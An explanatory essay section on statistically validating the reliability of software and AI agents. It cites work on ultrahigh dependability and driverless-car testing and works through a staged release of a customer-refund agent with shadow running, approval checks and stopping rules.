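Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead us to expect. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate, they calculated the chance that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t as

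t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same confidence in a billion hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Other evidence helps, such as a developer's record with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it was not enough when the required reliability was several orders of magnitude beyond what testing could show. They argued that designers should avoid needing such extreme reliability from software. For example, British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

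*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula for flawless trials to driverless cars. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars matched the human injury rate.

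Waymo's cars have since driven nearly 275 million miles without a human driver. But they drove most of those miles after release, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove beforehand.

A success rate of 99.9% per task is much easier to test, because thousands of copies of an agent can work through separate requests in parallel and nobody has to wait years for a failure. The obstacle is closer to the one Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader had become more important.

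### Evidence from real work

A random sample of incoming requests avoids most of the bias that comes from choosing clean or difficult tasks. The sample has to include the confusing requests and should cover several weeks. Tests built from known failures are good for finding faults but cannot estimate how often customers will meet them. OpenAI built one set of safety tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking around cases that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

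Before the company relies on the agent, it can test the agent on real requests through shadow running. Staff do the work as usual while the agent handles a copy of each request, and the company compares the results. Only the staff's results take effect. When the results disagree, someone else should decide which was right, because staff make mistakes too. The comparison is weaker for conversations, because the customer replies to the employee and the company never learns how the customer would have answered the agent.

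Driverless-car companies do something similar with trained drivers who take over when a crash seems likely. Engineers then work out what the car would have done without the intervention, according to Kalra and Paddock. These reconstructions can be no more accurate than the model used to predict what would have happened next.

Mathematical proof can rule out particular failures that a test would probably miss. Suppose the agent fails disastrously on one task in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 test tasks without a disastrous failure, but at 10,000 tasks a day, it will have about one a day. If every refund must pass through a small conventional program, engineers may be able to prove that the program never pays more than the customer spent and never refunds the same order twice. The proof holds whatever the agent does, as long as it cannot send money by another route.

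Such a proof would not show that a customer was entitled to the refund. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a proof may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system itself. A small program is easier to describe correctly. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

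### A staged release with numbers

Suppose a company's agent could handle 10,000 requests a day. A check costs $2 and an undetected error costs $2,000, so checking every request stops saving money once the agent is 99.9% reliable. The company might release the agent in four stages, under rules set in advance.

| Stage | What the agent does | Random requests checked | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Handles copies of requests, with no effect | 473 | Continue if it fails at most once |
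| Approval | Handles about 170 requests a day, each checked before it takes effect | 4,742 over four weeks | Continue if it fails at most once |
| Limited release | Handles 1,000 requests a day alone | 100 a day for 30 days | Stop at the second failure |
| Full release | Handles all 10,000 alone | 1,000 a day | Stop at the second failure in one day |

Passing the shadow stage is evidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, and passing the approval stage is evidence that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. The approval checks cost about $9,500. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time has a 92% chance of passing the approval stage, while one that is right exactly 99.9% of the time has a 5% chance.

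Human checkers also miss rare errors, so the company should plant known mistakes among the requests to measure how many the checkers catch. If they catch only half, passing the approval stage supports 99.8% reliability, and the company would need about twice as many requests to support 99.9%.

The limited release protects against problems that the earlier stages missed. Suppose the agent's success rate falls to 99% once it works alone. It will then make ten errors a day, and the checkers will find about one a day, so the company will usually stop it after about two days and 20 errors, at a cost of up to $40,000. If the company had instead released the agent on all 10,000 requests with the same 100 daily checks, the agent would have made about 200 errors in those two days, costing up to $400,000.

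The plan therefore raises checks to 1,000 a day at full release. If reliability then fell to 99%, the checks would catch a second failure after about 2,000 requests, by which time the agent would again have made about 20 errors. These checks cost $2,000 a day, a tenth of the cost of checking every request. An agent that stayed at 99.99% would trigger a false alarm about once every seven months.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly recommends using reliability thresholds when deciding whether to release AI systems, following aviation's example. The refund company could also be stricter about errors that expose customers' records and stop the agent after the first one.

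### When the model changes

The evidence from these stages applies to one version of the agent. An update may fix a common fault and introduce a rare one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that a repair had added no new fault except to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing one. They also considered how much a good record should count. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at

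(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten updates have all kept the agent above 99.9%, the chance that the eleventh will too is therefore 11/12, or about 92%. That justifies some confidence in the next update, but not enough to skip the tests.

Some of the earlier work remains useful. A proof about the refund program still holds if that program hasn't changed. Within hours, the company can also run the new version on its stored requests and examine any that only the old version got right. But once developers use those requests to improve the agent, success on them no longer shows how well the agent will handle new ones.

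Repeating the approval stage would cost $9,500, less than the cost of checking every request for half a day. Time is the bigger problem, because an agent that changes every month would spend nearly all its time in a four-week approval stage. The company could keep the old version running while it tests the new one, if its supplier allows that. Otherwise, it could repeat the shadow stage and go straight to the limited release, but it would then have evidence of only 99% reliability when the new version starts to work alone.
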